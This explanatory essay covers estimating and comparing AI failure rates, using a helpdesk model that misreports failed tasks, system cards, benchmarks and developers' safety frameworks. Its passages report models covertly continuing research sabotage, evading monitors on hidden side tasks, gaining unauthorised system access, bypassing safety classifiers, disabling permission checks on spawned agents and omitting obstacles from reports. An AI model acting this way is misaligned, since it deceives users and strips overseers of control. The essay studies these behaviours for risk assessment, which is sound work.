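| 2.7 points | 50 | 7.3% |
| 8 points | 5 | 8.8% |

If deployments barely differ, this helpdesk's nine misreports are probably bad luck, and its estimated rate stays near the group average of 4%. The more deployments differ, the less useful that average is for estimating this helpdesk's rate, and the closer the estimate moves to its observed 9%.

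The method requires measuring the spread, which takes several tasks from each of several deployments. A developer that publishes only an average gives its customers m but not v. Customers can still calculate the estimate for narrow, medium and wide spreads, as in the table. If the helpdesk's limit is 10%, all three estimates are within it, but if the limit is 5%, the decision depends on the spread and the company needs a bigger trial.

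Imrey and Dawid show how much data from related groups can sharpen an estimate when there is little direct evidence. None of the 11 people in the lowest-risk of nine offender categories reoffended, which on its own is compatible with a reoffending rate of up to 26%. When they assumed that risk rises steadily from one category to the next and used the data from all nine, the interval narrowed to between 2% and 6%. If risk doesn't rise in that way, the narrower interval could be wrong.

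### When the group misleads

The worst error is to assume that failure rates vary little between deployments because their average is known precisely. A developer that had checked ten million tasks from the 1,000 deployments would have found about 6,000 failures and would know the average precisely. If an analyst added the trial's three failures in 100 tasks to that total, the estimate for the deployment would stay at 0.06%, when the correct estimate is 5%.

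A smooth curve can also fit badly. A beta distribution with the same average and variance as the failure rates of the 1,000 deployments gives an estimate of 2.4% after three failures in 100. This is about half the true rate, because the distribution spreads the deployments over rates that none of them has.

The estimate can also be wrong if the group data omit a kind of deployment. Suppose ten of the 990 good deployments actually fail in 1% of tasks. A deployment with that failure rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. So even after a clean trial, the chance that the company's deployment fails in 1% of tasks or more is still about 0.4%, more than 60 times the 0.006% in the original calculation. An analyst who allowed only for rates of 0.01% and 5% would never conclude that the rate was 1%, however many tasks the company ran.

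The group may also be too broad. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 deployments can issue refunds, and that all ten bad ones are among them. A helpdesk that issues refunds then starts with a 50% chance of a high rate, rather than 1%. After 100 clean tasks the chance is 0.6%, about a hundred times higher than a company would calculate from the whole group. After another 100 clean tasks, it falls below 0.01%. Even a multicalibrated predictor would help only if refund access were one of the properties on its list.

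### A procedure for the operator

An operator can put these ideas into practice in five steps:

1. Compare the deployment with the population behind the published rate, including the model version, instructions, tools, safeguards and kinds of task.
2. Adjust the starting estimate for known differences, by reweighting the tasks or using a narrower group. If no data exist for a difference, allow for a wider range of rates.
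3. Run a local trial.
4. Update the estimate from more than one plausible starting point, and see whether the decision changes.
5. Monitor the deployment after launch, with a trigger for action chosen in advance.

For the helpdesk, the trial should run the launch set-up on past tickets drawn at random from several months, and someone should check each result against the database. The company wants to know how often the model misreports failed tasks, so it also needs enough failures. If A fails on one ticket in five, it has to run about 500 tickets to get 100 failures.

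The trigger should be specific. For a deployment like those in the example, the company might suspend automatic refunds whenever it finds two or more failures in a batch of 100 checked tasks. At a true failure rate of 0.01%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in 20,000 batches. If the rate rose to 5%, the first batch would set off the alarm 96% of the time. If it rose to only 1%, the chance of an alarm would be 26% per batch, but 95% within ten batches.

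These figures apply only if the company checks a random sample of tasks. If it waits for complaints instead, it will miss customers who believed a false confirmation and haven't yet looked at their bank statements.

Imrey and Dawid warn that risk tools can "age-out" as the population changes, and the same applies to a local trial. The company should repeat the trial when the developer updates the model or the company changes the instructions or tools. The old results can then be part of the starting estimate, given less weight the bigger the change is.

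A local trial works best for failures that are common in the bad deployments. If the ten bad deployments failed in 0.1% of tasks instead of 5%, 100 clean tasks would only lower the chance of having a bad deployment from 1% to 0.9%. Cutting the odds to a tenth would take about 2,600 clean tasks. For failures that rare, a single company must rely mostly on evidence from other deployments and on safeguards that limit what the model can do.

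## From a lower rate to a lower risk

Suppose an old model fails on 0.2% of tasks and its successor on 0.05%, and both figures are exact. If the company running them goes from 1 million to 10 million tasks a year when it switches to the new model, its expected failures rise from 2,000 to 5,000 a year, even though the new model fails a quarter as often per task.

### Rate, exposure and severity

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

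expected harm = rate × exposure × severity

Here exposure is the number of tasks, and severity is the average harm per failure. Suppose the old model could issue only small refunds, and its failures cost $20 on average. The company lets the new model issue larger refunds, and the new model's failures cost $60 on average. The expected loss then rises from $40,000 to $300,000 a year.

The three factors tend to change together. People use a reliable model more often and give it more access, so a lower rate can itself increase exposure and severity.

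An average severity can also hide the failures that matter most. The average is $60 if every failure costs $60, but it is also about $60 if 4,999 failures cost $10 each and one costs $250,000. A test that measures how often the model makes $10 failures reveals little about how often it makes $250,000 ones, so an analyst needs a separate rate for each level of harm.

Whether failures have risen overall depends on who did the other 9 million tasks before. If staff did them and failed 0.2% of the time, there were 20,000 failures a year, and the new model has cut them to 5,000. If nobody did them, the extra 3,000 failures are new. Neither total matters to a customer with a single refund, whose chance of a failure has fallen by three-quarters.

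### The best-aligned model with the greatest risk

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model was the best-aligned it had released, meaning the one that behaved most as its developer intended, but that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. "How can these claims all be true at once?" the company asked, in a passage quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It answered by analogy that a seasoned mountaineering guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs.

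The card gives three reasons. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves or misunderstands a request. It often works in ways that users find less intuitive, which makes mistakes harder to notice. And because it does well on its own, people give it more freedom and check it less.

The first reason concerns severity and the third exposure. The second concerns whether anyone stops a harmful action in time, which Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report on the same model, treats as a separate factor. For a model to cause harm, it must attempt the harmful action, and the attempt must succeed. That gives a longer formula:

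expected harm = rate of attempts × exposure × chance of success × severity

A model can attempt harmful actions at a lower rate than its predecessor and still pose a higher risk. Suppose Mythos Preview attempts harmful actions a third as often per task as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. If it also does twice as many tasks, each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, and each success does 50% more harm, then expected harm doubles. Risk rises whenever the combined increase in the other factors outweighs the fall in the rate.

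The claims can be consistent without being true, and these multiples are invented. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and a reader can't check a verbal rating by multiplying its parts. The report does support the claim that risk rose. Anthropic's staff used the model widely for research, model training and security, sometimes without frequent human involvement, and the model was much better than earlier ones at working around restrictions. But only a small set of outside customers had access, so Anthropic left harm from external use out of the assessment.

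"Best-aligned" also summarises many behaviours, and not all of them improved. In one test in the system card, models took over a task in which someone had already begun to compromise research in small ways. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 3%. When Mythos Preview continued, its actions differed from its written reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. If those figures describe the same version of the model, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage covertly in about 4.6% of cases, about 30 times the 0.15% rate for Opus 4.6.

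The set-up is artificial because the models didn't start the sabotage. But undermining safety research accounts for two of the six routes to catastrophe that Anthropic analyses in the risk report. For those two routes, this rate matters more than a lower average over dozens of other behaviours.

Anthropic concludes from the comparison with earlier models that maintaining safeguards as models improve is not enough, and that progress on them has to accelerate. Under the formula, if a new model is twice as likely to succeed at a harmful action and does twice as much damage, its rate of attempts has to fall to a quarter of the earlier model's to keep the risk the same, and further if people use it more.

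### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's later assessments show that a risk rating can follow a measured rate only loosely. In a report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Two of the system cards it published after the one for Mythos Preview cover its most capable models at the time: the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. In each pair, the two products have the same weights, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is available only to vetted users.

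| Model | Alignment compared with earlier models | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Best so far | Very low, but higher than before |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | Very low |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | Slightly behind Opus 5, ahead of Mythos 5 | Low |

In June, alignment was slightly worse than in April, capability was higher, and the general public could use the model for the first time. Anthropic acknowledged that general release opened new pathways to harm, and added two of them to its analysis: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. Yet the rating stayed at "very low". That rating can be right if better safeguards made up the difference or if "very low" covers a wide range of risks, but two models with the same rating may not be equally risky. The labels are also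 easy to confuse. The rating appeared as "low" in the card's summary for two weeks, until Anthropic corrected it to match the body.

Anthropic next changed the rating in its August risk report, raising it to "low" because of recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of any new model's test results. It added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An incident that makes a developer less sure of its own argument is evidence, although The Next Web describes the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

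Such doubts can raise expected risk considerably. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01%, but allows a 1% chance that it has misjudged the model and the true figure is 1%. Its overall estimate is then about 0.02%. If an incident raises the chance of misjudgement from 1% to 5%, the estimate triples to 0.06%, even though the developer still thinks 0.01% is probably right.

The September card also reports how often models succeed. In a test of whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also moved its monitoring from Opus 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.8. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without written reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against the old one. The stronger monitor therefore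 offset the model's greater skill when the model reasoned in writing, but not when it didn't. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 isn't significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was when it was deployed, which is generous given the 22% success rate without written reasoning.

### Rare failures at scale

A failure that happens once in a million tasks has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 runs. In 10 million uses, it should happen about ten times. Developers can therefore discover a kind of failure only after release, even if their tests were well designed and the model never changed.

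The incidents behind the August rating are a similar case. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. That is about 2 per 100,000 transcripts. If the incidents were independent, that count would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. At a rate of 2 per 100,000, a test of 500 runs would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one such incident.

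The true rate may be higher, because the scan missed a set of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The rate also applies to unusual conditions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models in the first three incidents were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access, so it would make no sense to multiply the rate by the number of ordinary conversations.

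Small percentages from real use need the same care. Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. At a rate of 0.01%, 100 million completions would include 10,000 such cases. The company says the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue an independent goal, which is relevant to how severe the cases are but doesn't reduce their number.

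*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting a model's behaviour over more queries than a test includes. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is practically zero for most queries, but Jones and colleagues found that the highest value in a set tends to grow predictably with the number of queries.

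An analyst first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The analyst can then fit a line to the riskiest queries in a test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. About one query in 100 reaches the first value and one in 1,000 the second. Making the query ten times rarer has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third, and on a straight line every further factor of ten shrinks it by another third:

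| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

None of the tested queries would produce the behaviour more than once in 10,000 attempts. But a million queries would probably include one that produces it about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method requires estimates of very small probabilities, and the importance sampling used by Angell, Singhal and colleagues can help produce them. It also assumes that deployment queries resemble the test queries. An attacker looking for a weak point doesn't choose queries at random, and may find a one-in-a-million query within an afternoon.

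### Copies that fail together

Multiplying a rate by exposure gives the expected number of failures, but doesn't show whether they happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose 1,000 companies run copies of the same model, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any day. That is one failure a day on average. If the copies fail independently, a day with ten or more failures should come about once in ten million days. If all the failures have one shared trigger, such as a faulty update, there could be 999 days without a failure followed by a day on which all 1,000 copies fail.

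A thousand failures in one day can do far more harm than one a day for a thousand days, even though the average rate is the same. Support staff can't handle them all at once, and companies can't turn to each other for help.

Copies of one model share the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, and agents that can communicate may also influence each other. In July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the same attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to a count that the evaluation group METR published in August.

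Shared weaknesses also make copies poor at checking each other. Suppose the helpdesk has a second copy of model A review every report on a failed task. If the second copy misses 10% of misreports, the rate falls from 4% to 0.4%. But if the second copy misses 70% because it is misled by the same wording as the first, the rate falls only to 2.8%.

A large number of attempts can also help the developer, because each one is another chance to catch the model. If monitoring catches 10% of attempts and its misses are independent, there is a 96% chance that it catches at least one of 30. Anthropic relies on this when it argues that catching a fairly low percentage of a model's attempts to plant hidden weaknesses in code would probably be enough to prevent significant harm. But if all 30 attempts exploit the same blind spot, the chance of catching any of them is no better than with a single attempt.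 Some harms also need only one success. Anthropic accepts that there could be serious consequences if a model launched even one unmonitored copy of itself inside the company.

### Five baselines for one model

To call a risk low or lower, a writer needs something to compare it with. Suppose model A misreports 4% of failed tasks at the helpdesk. The figures for the baselines are invented:

| Baseline | Its rate | Result for model A |
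|---|---|---|
| A's predecessor | 6% | A third lower |
| Competitor's model B | 2% | Twice as high |
| Fixed reference system | 5% | A fifth lower |
| Human staff, without any model | 1% | Four times as high |
| Absolute limit | 3% | Over the limit |

All five results are correct. Comparing A with its predecessor shows whether the developer is making progress. The comparison with B helps a customer choose between the two products, and the staff figure helps a company decide whether to use a model at all. Only the comparison with the limit shows whether A is good enough, and someone had to decide where to set that limit.

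MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, combined two of these baselines in version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety benchmark released in December 2024. The benchmark grades a system by comparing its share of unsafe responses with that of a reference built from two small open-weight models. A system is "Poor" if its rate is more than three times the reference rate, "Fair" if it is 1.5 to 3 times, "Good" if it is half to 1.5 times, and "Very Good" if it is less than half. The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% of responses to be unsafe, whatever the reference rate.

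An advantage of a fixed reference is that a competitor can't change it by releasing a carelessly built model. But a grade still depends on which systems are in the reference. On AILuminate's scale, a system with 1.2% unsafe responses would be "Good" against a reference at 1% and "Poor" against one at 0.3%. Grades from before and after an update to the reference therefore aren't comparable.

A model's marginal risk is the difference between its risk and the baseline's. Anthropic uses its older model Opus 4.8 as the baseline when it concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no additional help with cyber tasks. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead, so the conclusion is reasonable as long as the classifiers work. But the comparison leaves out whatever risk Opus 4.8 already poses.

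The baseline in a comparison with "existing tools" can shift in the same way. If each release makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than with the tools already available, each increase looks small. But after ten releases, the attacker is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start. Comparing every model with the tools of a fixed year, such as 2023, would show the total increase.

### When the baseline is a competitor

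The most disputed baseline is a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how developers use this baseline in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a framework, and at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

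OpenAI's April 2025 framework has some of the most detailed conditions for reducing safeguards. OpenAI may reduce its own if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and remain more protective than the other developer.

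Anthropic's policy became more permissive. In 2023, it allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. From October 2024, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. The risk report on Mythos Preview, written under the later third version of the policy, assesses both marginal and absolute risk.

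Meta's framework has the strongest wording. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because the attacker could have used the other. Williams and colleagues at GovAI say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition. They describe a similar problem in law, in which a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

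The companies' reasoning is strongest for misuse. If an attacker can already get help with a weapon from one model, a second model that offers the same help may add little risk. Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may use the best-known model, and two models with different strengths can be more useful than either alone.

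The reasoning fails for accidents, because the number of accidents depends on how many people use each product. Suppose two developers' models each have a billion conversations a year. One gives dangerous medical advice in 1 conversation per 100,000 and the other in 1 per million, for a total of 11,000 cases a year. If the safer developer relaxes its safeguards to match its competitor's rate, its model is still no worse than the competitor's, but the total nearly doubles to 20,000.

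Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, two could double that chance. If the models fail independently, the chance of at least one event is 1.99%, which is almost double. If they would fail only in the same circumstances, the chance stays at 1%, but any failure would involve both models, and they might make each other's behaviour worse.

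A company also has to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work. Competitors may keep safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and published results may come from tests that aren't comparable. Even a developer's own models can be hard to classify. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to resolve these doubts in its own favour.

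### Relative or absolute risk

The main argument for relative risk is that people can measure it. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has the data to reliably estimate the chance that a given model will cause one. Williams and colleagues accept this and call marginal risk a generally sensible approach. A developer can run two models on the same test and learn which one helps an attacker more, without knowing how many attackers there are.

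Other industries use the idea too. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as good as the existing state of the art, so the baseline improves as the technology does. A baseline set by the least careful competitor can get worse, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

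Google DeepMind makes a related argument in its September 2025 framework. Some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, so a company that adopts them alone takes on the burden for little benefit. This argument has some merit, because total risk could rise if strict safeguards drive users to a more dangerous product. But it supports common rules more than it supports each company's right to lower its own safeguards.

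Suppose five developers each cause 100 serious incidents a year, and the only rule is that each must cause fewer than its worst competitor. If one developer cuts its safeguards and causes 300, the other four may each go up to 299. The total rises from 500 to almost 1,500, and all four still comply with the rule. OpenAI's rule also requires that the change not meaningfully increase overall risk. This prevents such a rise only if the company measures the total and counts other developers' cuts as well as its own. If ten cuts each raise total risk by 3%, which might not seem meaningful, together they raise it by 34%.

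In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic tries to avoid this problem. Besides the risk that its systems add to everyone else's, it considers how much risk there would be if all developers had similar models and practices, and concludes that this would also be very low. A company can't pass that second test just because its competitors are worse. But Anthropic's "absolute" risk is hypothetical, since other developers don't have the same practices, and the risk that people face could be higher.

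For common failures, an absolute limit is practical. A company that will accept at most 2,000 failures a year can give a model 10 million tasks only if the model's failure rate is 0.02% or lower. The new model from the start of this section, at 0.05%, could do at most 4 million. For catastrophes, no test can verify a failure rate low enough to be worth setting as a limit, so the limit has to apply to something people can check, such as what the model can do, which systems it can reach and who may use it.

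## How to report a comparative claim

People who compare two models usually know how many runs they did, how the grader worked and why they chose those models, but readers often don't because published results leave these details out.

### What safety benchmarks report

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

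A pass/fail rate is a legitimate result, but it counts a $10 refund error and a $250,000 one equally. Benchmarks also typically report it without a confidence interval. Almost all of them acknowledge uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer that doesn't help a reader judge whether a two-point gap is more than noise. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such a rate an "observed frequency" instead of a probability.

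The case study is AIR 2024, a benchmark based on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its designers compared the grader's judgments with people's and found close agreement (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But the benchmark reports figures such as an 89% refusal rate without an uncertainty interval.

The review counts every benchmark equally, no matter how many developers use it, so the 79% applies to benchmarks, not to the safety results that buyers and regulators see.

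### How often Chinese developers publish results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that the firm found results for 31 models (3.6%), of which only nine (1.1% of all the models) had results published at or before launch, and found nothing for 813.

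Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* that another 16 results appeared after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Only four of the nine launch documents covered behavioural safety.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the strict definition that the result depends on. A release counted only if its developer had published a specific finding about that model, for example on harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model did not count, and a flagship's results did not count for its other sizes. A company that publishes findings only on its flagship would therefore score 100% if it released nothing else, but 10% if it released the model in ten sizes.

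According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis itself warned against turning the companies' shares into a safety ranking, because the companies name and count versions differently. The count also measures disclosure rather than testing, since companies may test in private. A search of developers' own documents could also miss tests by outside organisations. The newsletter ChinAI describes one from July 2025, in which CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT anonymises most of the test results it reports.

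The Indian Express notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some major launches, but calculating a percentage would require counting all their releases by the same rules. Without that baseline, SemiAnalysis's figure for Chinese companies can't show that they disclose less than American ones, however likely that seems.

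Antipov's headline claims much more than the count shows. In translation, it says that China threw out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. His article is more careful and explains that a missing result doesn't mean that no test was run.

### Comparisons in a system card

OpenAI does publish system cards, so its comparisons show what readers get when a developer discloses a good deal. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes several from the safety overview of the GPT-6.2 card:

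- GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed "similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations".
- Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.
- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

All three name the comparison model, but none gives a rate, a number of runs, an interval, the test conditions or the reason for choosing that model. An overview has to be short, and the card has separate sections on individual tests, but anyone who quotes only the overview passes on a comparison that others can't check.

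"Similarly" is a claim of equivalence, but the overview gives no margin for it. Astra is also a strange baseline for GPT-6.2 Sol, because OpenAI already had a GPT-6 Sol, described in its card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published six weeks earlier. A customer upgrading from GPT-6 Sol needs to know how the new model differs from it, and a comparison with Astra doesn't show that.

The statement about omitted obstacles is closest to the helpdesk claim. Checking it against the rate on each model's own card may not work, because the cards may not contain the same test. The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test for deceiving users called "Coding Deception", while the OpenAI card for GPT-6.2 includes one called "Blocker Deception". Even if these are versions of the same test, the scenarios or the grader may have changed. The safe comparison is between two rates that OpenAI measured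 together and published in the same place.

OpenAI also says that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, but anyone citing a jailbreak rate for these models now needs to state whether it was measured before or after the adjustment.

Greater evaluation awareness makes the claim of similar alignment harder to interpret. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and reads similar scores as a sign of "losing ground". That may be right, but OpenAI's study of coding agents and warnings showed that a model can also do worse in a test than in real work. Similar test scores could therefore hide either worse or better behavior in real use.

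Fuller comparisons don't need much more space. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave an interval for its blind comparison of gpt-5-thinking and o3.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is another useful example. It is about capability, but its form would also suit a claim about behaviour. CAISI judges that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. That class has a cut-off date and a finite list of members, so the claim does not cover later models. CAISI also names two American models that did better, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and one that did about as well, Opus 4.6.

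Its charts of maths, software and science results have error bars, with a note that each bar shows one standard error. Without the note, many readers would take the bars for 95% intervals. If two models have equal standard errors and their bars just touch, the gap between their scores is about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. For two equally capable models tested independently, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

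### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers reports on dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it disclose what a test measures, how they ran it and how they used the result in their decisions. It is meant for reports on individual models, so it offers little help with claims about a class of models.

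Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for safety benchmarks in general. They want testers to record the exact model version, access date, settings, system prompt and grader version, because small changes to any of these can affect a result. They also want each benchmark to list the risks it doesn't cover, which only 72 of the 210 do.

Another recommendation is to weight failure rates by how often the relevant requests occur, as with the helpdesk's tasks. Two chat services that each give a harmful answer to 2% of requests about weapons get the same benchmark score. But if such requests are ten times as common on one service, that service gives harmful answers ten times as often.

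One of their proposals, to treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on deployment risk and add a safety margin, is less convincing. It is sensible when real use is harder than the test, or when a model behaves better because it recognises the test. But a test built from prompts that made earlier models fail can greatly overstate the deployment rate. One such test overstated the rate of violent content from GPT-5.4 more than a thousandfold, and a safety margin would have increased the error.

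Official guidance, such as the International Network's advice on consistent grading and settings, covers the conditions of a comparison but not the reference class. None of the Network's ten recommendations addresses how testers chose the models, how closely those models are related, or whether another grouping would change the conclusion. A developer could follow all ten and still write "open-weight models are riskier" from results on one open-weight model.

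### A reporting form

The form below adds the missing items. Its right-hand column describes the helpdesk comparison, assuming testers ran each model ten times on the same 50 scenarios.

| Item | What to state | Helpdesk example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | One behaviour and one comparison | A misreports failed tasks more often than B |
| Estimand | The population of tasks and the behaviour counted | Share of failed refund and order-change tasks that the model reports as done |
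| Test conditions | Versions, instructions, tools, attempts, safeguards and grader, for each model | The same for both; one attempt; grader checks messages against the database |
| Class members | Every model tested, its developer and family, and who chose it and when | A and B only, the company's two candidates |
| Results per model | Events, runs and scenarios, with an interval that allows for repeated scenarios | A: 20 of 500 runs (1.8–8.8%). B: 10 of 500 (0.6–6.0%) |
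| Baseline | The comparison model, the reason for choosing it, and the difference | B, the other candidate; 2 points (−0.5 to 4.5) |
| Rival classes | Results under other reasonable groupings | Refunds: A 7%, B 1%. Order changes: A 1%, B 3% |
| Unsupported uses | The likeliest misreadings | Claims about other models; a forecast for one helpdesk; a claim about severity |

The intervals are based on an assumed correlation of 0.3 between runs on the same scenario. The interval for the difference is also based on the assumption that the same scenarios tend to be hard for both models.

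A good description of the estimand also shows readers what the test leaves out. An early demonstration version of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, does this in one sentence. It covers text conversations in Simplified Chinese between a general-purpose chat model and a naive or moderately knowledgeable user who intends harm. Readers can see that this excludes expert attackers, conversations in English and agents that issue refunds.

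If a claim is about a class of models, the entry listing the members should also include how many developers and model families they come from, and whether the testers drew up the list before seeing any results.

A claim about a country needs results from other countries for comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, gave failing grades to one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral). The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one. One failing company in each region doesn't show that the regions are equally safe, but it does show that failing grades aren't unique to China, so naming the company is more precise than calling it "Chinese".

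Rankings in the same index changed over time, which is a reason to date every claim. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A buyer who relied on the earlier ranking would have had those two companies in the wrong order.

The last item in the form should name the most likely misuse of the claim, since a general warning about limitations is easy to ignore. OpenAI gives a specific warning about its adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

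### The helpdesk claim, rewritten

The original claim was that A misreports failed tasks in 4% of test runs and B in 2%, that models like A are therefore twice as risky, and that the helpdesk running A will misreport one failed task in 25. With the evidence in the form, the writer could replace it with three statements:

1. On the same 50 scenarios, with ten runs each, A misreported 4% of failed tasks and B 2%. The difference was 2 points (95% interval −0.5 to 4.5). A probably misreports more often on tasks like these, but the test doesn't establish it.
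2. A has open weights and B does not. We tested one model of each kind, so we can't say whether open-weight models misreport more often.
3. About 20% of our own failed tasks are refunds. Weighted that way, the test results come to about 2% for A and 3% for B, which is too close to separate them. These are starting estimates, and we will check 100 failed tasks from past tickets before launch.

"Probably" in the first statement means a chance of roughly 94%, based on the same kind of calculation used for independent runs. The phrase "twice as risky" was removed because the test measured only a rate.

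With more models, the testers could make the second statement more informative. Using the invented results for eight models, they would report the average and range for each class, and a buyer would learn that openness is a poor guide to misreporting.

The original claim gave the company a reason to reject A. The third statement, which uses the company's own mix of tasks, leaves little reason to prefer either model, so the company could reasonably choose based on price or speed.

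### When a coarse rate is enough

An obvious objection is that people may ignore warnings if every alarming figure comes with eight qualifications. A buyer may have only a week to choose among models that nobody has tested properly, and a regulator may have to write a rule for models that don't exist yet. A developer with something to hide can also always ask for more data.

The form is for claims about how often something happens and which models do it more often. Many warnings don't need a rate. One confirmed case is enough to show that a model can attack systems outside its assignment, and testers should publish such a case at once.

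A coarse class rate can also be good enough for some decisions. Suppose six of 20 tested open-weight models exceeded a company's limit for misreporting, and the company is considering deploying another. If the company knows nothing else about that model, its best estimate is about a 30% chance that the model exceeds the limit too. Deploying a model over the limit would cost $100,000, and a $2,000 trial would detect the problem.

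The trial is worth running if the chance is above 2%. The company should run it even if the class rate is wrong by a factor of ten, so the rate is reliable enough for this decision even though the class is mixed and the sample is small.

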